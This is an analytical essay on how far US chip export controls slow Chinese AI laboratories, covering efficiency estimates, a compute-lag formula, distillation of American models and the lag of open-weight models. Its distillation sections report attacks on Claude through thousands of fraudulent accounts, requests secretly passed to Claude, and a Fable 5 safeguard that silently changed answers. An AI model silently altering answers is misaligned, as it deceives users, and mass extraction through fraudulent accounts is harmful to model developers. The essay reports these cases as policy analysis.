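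Gundlach and colleagues tested an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding other researchers' results still gave less than a hundredfold gain for small models.

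Much of the rest seems to have come from changes that matter more as runs get larger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high level of error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one, which takes a larger run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this switch and a better balance between model size and data produced 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they can account for.

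The conclusions extrapolate from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ operations to a scale of 10²³, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The models in the experiments had no more than 29 million parameters, whereas V3 has 671 billion. Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress came from better data, which the experiments didn't examine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated efficiency from benchmark scores instead. It found gains of four- to fivefold a year in two families of models but had too little data to test whether the gains depended on scale.

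American and Chinese laboratories all already use Transformers, the most important of these changes. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the post-2017 improvements they tested helped small and large training runs about equally. This is some reason to doubt that the next method will mainly help the laboratory with the most chips.

Scale could still favour that laboratory in another way. Performance improves faster with compute for Transformers than it did for LSTMs, so a given ratio of compute makes a bigger difference. And if many past efficiency gains appeared only because runs got larger, a laboratory whose compute stops growing won't get all such gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that the gains would have been much smaller if compute hadn't grown.

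### Turning a compute gap into a delay

A simple formula based on effective compute shows how far a chip shortage might set a laboratory back. Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

Suppose the leader has G times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of g each year. After L years, the follower has gᴸ/G times what the leader has today. It reaches the leader's present level when gᴸ equals G, which gives:

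L = ln(G) / ln(g)

Multiplying the growth of training compute by the growth of efficiency gives an estimate of g. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. Epoch AI has newer figures for related quantities. Spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Our latest work*. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*. Fourfold annual growth is therefore a reasonable estimate for training compute, but perhaps a little high.

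Efficiency is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year, including one from *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and co-authors. Ho's more recent best guess, which also counts training after the initial stage, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* relies on subjective weights for different levels of capability.

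The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year. Its two gaps are Rhodium Group's projections for 2027, 6-fold on the current path and 12-fold with robust enforcement.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute | Delay with a 6-fold gap | Delay with a 12-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 10 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 12 times | 9 months | 12 months |
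| 10 times | 40 times | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50 times | 200 times | 4 months | 6 months |

Under Ho's best guess, a 6-fold gap delays the follower by about 6 months and a 12-fold gap by about 8. Strict enforcement would double the gap but add only a little over 2 months. Even a 25-fold gap, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in 2026, would delay the follower by less than 11 months. The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so the controls would have to create a very large gap to cause a long delay.

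A short delay can still matter when progress is fast. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, a laboratory that is 6 months behind has about a sixth of the leader's effective compute. At 12-fold growth, a laboratory would have to be 9 months behind to be at the same disadvantage.

The formula assumes that both sides use equally good methods. If American laboratories had secret methods that made them three times as efficient, a 6-fold gap in chips would become an 18-fold gap in effective compute, and the delay would rise from 6 months to more than 9. Distillation and published weights could shorten the delay. Data matters too, because DeepSeek can read about a rival's algorithms without getting its training data.

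Equal growth is an even more doubtful assumption, because the controls are supposed to slow China's growth. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year for everyone, but training compute only doubles each year in China while it quadruples in America. A 6-fold gap in compute then becomes 12-fold after one year and 24-fold after two. The time China needs to reach the level America has at each point rises from 7 months to 10 and then to 13. Controls that seem weak in a single year can have a larger effect if they keep slowing compute growth.

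Finally, Rhodium Group compares countries, but the formula applies to individual training runs. If the leading Chinese laboratory had half of its country's compute and the leading American one had a quarter, a 6-fold national gap would shrink to a 3-fold gap between the two laboratories, or a lag of less than 4 months. A Chinese laboratory that has to share chips with many others, or needs most of its chips to serve users, would be further behind.

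These are rough estimates of one cause of delay. The time Chinese models take to match American ones is a more direct measure of delay, but it reflects talent, data and copying as well as chips.

### Cheaper answers

The price of using AI is falling quickly too. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* cites one study that found annual falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Another found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and only about a 3-fold fall on a harder set.

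Using 13 as the growth rate in the lag formula would be a mistake, because it measures the fall in the price users pay for answers, not in the compute a developer needs for training. It matters more for how many answers a country can produce. If the price fell only because each answer needed fewer operations, a country with a twelfth of its rival's compute could, about a year later, produce as many answers of today's quality as the rival can now.

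However, part of the fall comes from better chips and from competition between sellers, and China can't count on getting the better chips. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove both influences by looking only at open models and adjusting for the falling price of hardware, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. At that rate, a 12-fold shortage would take more than two years to make up. By then, people may also want more from the models, such as longer reasoning or agents that work for hours, which would use up some of the saving.

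### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, but uses only 49 billion for each token, a third more than V3. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. Aesop Academy (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that V4-Pro needs about a quarter of the operations per token and a tenth of the attention memory that V3.2 does. Those figures are for texts of a million tokens, so the savings are probably smaller for short questions. Large memory savings are especially useful on Huawei's chips.

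Reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips, but Gizchina (2026) notes that DeepSeek had not disclosed its training hardware. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports a narrower claim from Huawei that its chips were used for part of the training of Flash, one of the two V4 models. Huawei's claim is more believable, since DeepSeek had earlier given up an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips. It is also consistent with Nvidia chips having done most of the training. There is less doubt that V4 can run on Huawei's chips, because Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend supernodes supports both models.

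The commentary *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model up to half a year behind the leaders. The table gives 6 months for a 6-fold gap, with a plausible range of 4 to 10 months, so the close agreement may be luck.

DeepSeek was unusually open about its shortage of chips. According to The Daily Star, it said that V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much to use as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Pro uses only about four times as many active parameters per token, so the extra arithmetic doesn't explain the whole price difference. Its much larger memory use could explain some of the rest. But a company has little reason to advertise that it can't serve its best model to everyone who wants it, so the shortage was probably real.

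After more than a year of further efficiency gains, DeepSeek could train and publish a model close to the best American ones but could not supply it cheaply. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply when Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes arrived, so it was relying on more chips to solve the problem.

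## Distillation from American models

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data the company obtained through "malicious distillation". If distillation could replace compute, the United States could block every chip shipment and still lose much of its lead.

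### What a student learns from a teacher

In the original method of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the word somebody wrote. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so other developers train on the text of the answers instead. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is a use of synthetic data, though most people now call it distillation.

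Text alone can still teach a model a lot, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small open model of 3 billion parameters. The model solved 3 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when trained only on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 percent when trained on step-by-step reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Part of that gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer, since the model scored under 1 percent before this training. On a harder set, the reasoning raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

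CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four ways a laboratory can use a stronger model to train another: writing new training data, supplying chains of reasoning, cleaning existing data, and grading the attempts of the model being trained during reinforcement learning. A capable grader is useful because some tasks, such as writing a program of thousands of lines, are much harder to grade than a sum.

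The main saving from distillation is probably in data. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, suspects in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that Chinese laboratories distil because models are much cheaper and less trouble than human experts. China has plenty of experts who could do the work if necessary. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack the data that large technology companies get from their other businesses. That explanation looks weaker now that Anthropic has accused Alibaba, one of those large companies, of the biggest distillation campaign.

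Followers might also need fewer experiments if they copy what already works. If so, a larger share of their research compute should go to final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fits it but Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

Distillation doesn't require the student's developer to have the chips that run the teacher. Those chips stay in a data centre that serves an American company, and only text crosses the border, so export rules on chips barely apply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but this is its own policy, not a requirement of the chip rules.

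### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on Claude's answers without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought skill in coding and in using software tools, while DeepSeek sought skill in reasoning and also had Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

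None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from technical records and that other companies sometimes saw the same activity, but outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories, has long supported export controls, and used the accusations to argue for them. These interests are a reason to be more careful with its view of what distillation achieves than with its counts.

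Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers:

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
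| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

The seventh, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept copies for training. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. If that is right, American chips were also handling a small share of the two Chinese companies' customer requests.

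These counts are rough. Anthropic had earlier told senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July accounts for at most about 90 million of the later total. That leaves some 60 million for May and June, about twice the earlier figure for all three months from April to June. Unless the first count stopped early in June, it missed many exchanges.

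The September advisory from the three agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. It called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models. Some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the American companies, so the advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation. The Next Web reports that none of the six firms responded to requests for comment.

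China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate training method, but this description doesn't address the charge of fraudulent accounts.

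### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters looked for evidence on the Chinese side by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Its story *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, reports that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, that companies had written software to automate it, and that specialist workers were preparing the training material.

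In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate the answers, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, GPT-4o wrote plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, and these plans helped train a smaller model to do the same.

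The researchers were describing their own work, so this is good evidence that the practice is common, but it is much weaker evidence of how heavily China's best models depend on it. The one dataset whose size Reuters gives is tiny, and several of the teacher models were already old. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to use American models.

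A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Lambert guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the total for the 16 million exchanges at 160 to 400 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even if a single laboratory had all the exchanges, they would equal only 1 to 3 percent of one full training set. The amount of distinct text is probably smaller still, since an agent working through a long task often sends the same material back to the model at each step.

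But laboratories mostly use such data after pre-training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference. DeepSeek taught R1's reasoning to smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens of examples at this stage. The 16 million exchanges amount to 8 to 20 times that.

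DeepSeek's share alone would be 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. The upper end matches the amount DeepSeek used to distill R1's reasoning into other models. Lambert still expected it to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, because the requests looked like a small team's experiments.

By the summer the quantities were no longer small. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26 percent of V3's training set. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. Anthropic has an interest in that finding too, but it fits what DeepSeek achieved with 800,000 examples.

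### Does distillation replace chips or need them?

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". Taken literally, this is too strong. Training a model the size of V3 on 400 billion tokens takes:

6 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 9 × 10²² operations

At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the November rule, could do this in about four days.

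The claim is much more convincing for the rest of the work. Someone first has to pre-train the student, which for V3 took 37 times as many tokens. A lab can start from a published model instead, but then its student begins no better than everyone else's. Reinforcement learning comes after distillation, and Lambert considers it the main obstacle to catching up this way. The model has to learn from its own attempts, which a stronger model's answers can't replace, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Beren likewise thinks distilled data mostly prepares a model for this stage, where the larger gains come.

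Laboratories could use an American model to grade those attempts. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that this matters much, because models grade unreliably and the strongest are too expensive to use in such quantities. CNAS thinks grading matters more, but admits that nobody can yet measure its effect.

One result suggests that a good teacher model can replace a lot of reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models to imitate a large one, which took about a tenth of the chip-hours that reinforcement learning would have taken and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Imitation worked better because a teacher can correct every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which Alibaba could see because it owned the teacher.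 A laboratory that only gets text from Claude can't use it.

### How close a student gets

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A shortage of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Richer laboratories can also use better algorithms, but distillation mainly helps laboratories that are behind, because only they have a stronger model to learn from.

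Its best direct evidence comes from the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
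| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student did fairly well on MATH but scored less than half as well as its teacher on GPQA, so an estimate of the compute saved based on mathematics alone would be far too high. Using a wider range of tests, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It acknowledges that its evidence is thin. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, which matched rival models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several reasons for this.

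*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also found a limit in controlled experiments with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only until the student had enough compute or data, and larger students needed more compute to reach that point. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well. If a teacher had to be trained just to make one student, training the student directly was more efficient. Distillation saves compute for a Chinese laboratory because an American company has already trained the teacher.

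These experiments used the teacher's full probabilities and fairly small models, so the exact thresholds may not apply to Claude and Kimi. The general pattern is still evidence against the idea that a laboratory could replace chips with copied answers indefinitely.

If distillation made a Chinese laboratory's compute go three times as far, a 12-fold compute gap would shrink to 4-fold. Assuming effective compute grows 40-fold a year, the delay would fall from about 8 months to between 4 and 5. That would more than cancel the roughly 2 months that strict enforcement adds.

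There is a limit to how short the delay can get, though, because nobody can distil a model before its owner lets people use it. American companies can use their best models internally for months, or sell them only to selected customers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not available to the general public. Distillation can help a laboratory catch up with the best public model of some months earlier, but the laboratory needs its own research, and the chips to do it, to get ahead of that model.

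Sources disagree on whether distilled models must always be worse than the originals. In April the White House wrote that models built by unauthorised distillation only appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Both could be right, since a laboratory can build a model by distillation and then improve it with its own reinforcement learning.

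The accusations against Moonshot also suggest that labs still need chips when they distill. In July 2026 the US government accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If answers from Claude could replace chips, Moonshot would have had little reason to risk using banned ones.

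Distillation probably does more to relax the limit on volume. The 14-billion-parameter student in the table needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as R1 and about a fiftieth of the memory for its weights, yet solves almost as many mathematics problems. Such a model may be enough for a factory that needs one narrow skill. Chinese researchers have also proposed distilled models for surveillance, military and cyber operations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

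### Safeguards, bills and threats of sanctions

American companies now try to detect distillation from patterns of use, check the identity of suspicious customers and hide more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction on how developers can reuse conversations that contain Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic first applied the restriction to accounts created from 31 August 2026, then extended it to all accounts on its newest top models. Some honest developers have had to rewrite their software as a result.

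Secret safeguards are harder to justify. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a safeguard in its Fable 5 model that could change an answer without telling the user. It promised to visibly redirect suspected distillation requests to a weaker model instead, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). But three months later the US agencies advised companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers subtly and without notice. The Next Web objects that companies would give worse answers to any ordinary customer they wrongly suspected, and the customer would have no way to know.

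The safeguards seem to have some effect. The Business Times linked them to the release date of GLM-5.5, and Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. But Anthropic says Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, so one company's safeguards may just move the problem to a competitor. Lambert thinks fully stopping distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models, and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

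The US government has discussed distillation more than it has acted on it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillation campaigns, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A bipartisan bill introduced in October would only produce federal guidance for companies, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). US officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

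The most serious threat is the Entity List, but as of mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese laboratory over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A listing would make it harder for the laboratory to get chips for its own training, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from asking Claude questions. It also wouldn't prevent indirect copying. As CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can distil them from that developer's model, and no American company can close their accounts there.

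## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and published model weights

Anyone who downloads published weights has the model itself, whereas distillation gives a laboratory only an imitation of a stronger model. Publication lets people obtain a capability without the chips needed to produce it, because copying the weights takes no accelerators.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and downloads in just over three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Training takes far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running K3 would need more than eight years to perform that many operations if each ran at the speed DeepSeek got from its chips.

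One laboratory with enough chips can therefore supply models to its whole country, however few chips everyone else there has for training. People there can download American weights just as easily, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all published some.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards.

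### The models

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and let customers use it on the company's servers the same day. It released the weights on 27 July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3. It runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence restrictive. A licence may matter to a company that takes legal advice, but it won't stop a buyer who is already ignoring export law.

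Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power used for post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Companies choose which test results to include in product announcements, so broader indices are a better guide.

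Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tests by Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* support the company's concern. They gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

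### How far behind are they?

Most estimates of the lag measure the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it, but they use very different tests.

Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of it for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test that asks models about photos of IKEA furniture being assembled. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and a few longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

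*How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, 8 of which have private questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

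| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 months when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, 3 months on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
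| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |

The gap between public and private benchmarks probably comes from training. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on that test. According to the analysis, open developers may do more of this, and their lag on real work could be even longer because large closed laboratories have more customers and more varied data.

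But the private figure may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this could have helped its models reach each score earlier.

K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggest. In July, American and British government institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about attacking software. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But CAISI, the American institute, found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June.

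The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the model's weakness in cyber tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained largely on Claude's answers would be trained on few good examples of advanced hacking. If so, some of the weakness comes from an American company's filters rather than a shortage of chips.

Finally, the lag depends on the day it is measured. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its weights came out, because no better open model had appeared. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If no other open model had overtaken it in the 100 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, its lag would have grown to more than six months. Measuring on release day therefore gives the smallest lag. Counting only publicly available models can also shorten it, since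 American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

These estimates compare open models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons gave similar results in 2026 because the best open models were Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* gets almost the same results for the period since July 2024 when it counts only Chinese open models. In Epoch AI's data from the spring, the published Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best unpublished model. On Raschka's measure, the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

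The sources disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI put it at 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. AISI found that it fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in July 2026. Another tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, reports a fall from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. These trends are not enough to show that the controls are starting to work or have stopped working.

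All the measures show some lag, and no current measure shows more than ten months. The earlier formula gave about six months for a 6-fold gap in compute, near the middle of that range. That is consistent with a chip shortage holding Chinese laboratories back, but it doesn't prove it.

### What it takes to run a copy

Memory, rather than computing speed, determines the minimum number of chips needed to run K3. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 H100s. K3 uses less than 4 percent of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different experts, so the chips have to keep all the experts in memory.

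Eighteen chips would leave almost no memory for the keys and values the model stores as it works on a text of up to a million tokens. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators, which would draw about 80 kilowatts if they were H100s. Renting 64 of Nvidia's newer B300s at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour would cost about $4 million a year.

A small hospital can't afford that, as Commey notes, but a ministry, a bank or a well-funded criminal group can. The November rule on rented chips barely affects users of this size, because its threshold of about 760 H100s allows 11 such systems in a single data centre. Eleven systems are far too few for a service with millions of users.

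Users who don't need their own copy of a model can pay a hosting company by the token. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a weaker model than Opus 4.5.

Smaller models need much less. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models released a year or less earlier. Its later data suggest that this was still roughly true in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on the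 ECI, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

A copy running on a gaming card may do worse than Qwen 3.5 Flash's score, because Alibaba's hosted version may be better than the weights people can download, and storing a model at 4 bits can make it slightly worse. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, scored 156.6, almost 12 points above Qwen 3.5 Flash. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So someone with a gaming card can run a model as good as last year's best, but considerably worse than this year's.

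### Who has to wait when a model is withheld

Commey's paper is about which people a developer delays by not publishing a dangerous model. It considers sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and a large, scattered group of defenders. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders access before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

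If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's example values are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has nothing after t years is:

P(no substitute) = e^(−λt)

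Without publication, 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still not have found another model after one year. Immediate publication therefore helps defenders more than adversaries if the model is equally useful to both. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

A group's rate is the sum of the rates for its separate routes, such as training its own model, stealing one, distilling one or downloading a foreign one. Suppose the adversary's own training contributes 0.25 of its rate of 0.95, and models trained by others contribute the remaining 0.70. A chip control that ended its training would raise the average wait from about 13 months to 17, while one that halved the training rate would add only two months. These shares are invented, but under any split, closing one route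 helps little while a faster one stays open.

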